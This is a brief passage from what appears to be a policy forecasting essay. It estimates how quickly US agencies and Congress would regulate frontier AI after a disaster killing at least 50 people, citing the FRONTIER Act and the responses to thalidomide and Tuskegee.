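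All of these numbers would change after a disaster. If a frontier model contributed to at least 50 deaths in the United States (the threshold for a catastrophe in the July version of the FRONTIER Act) and investigators could show how, an agency with existing powers would almost certainly act within three months, as the Securities and Exchange Commission did after the flash crash. The chance of a binding federal law within two years would rise to about 75 percent. The thalidomide and Tuskegee laws both passed that quickly. Two years without a law after such a disaster would be strong evidence that the biomedical pattern doesn't apply to AI.
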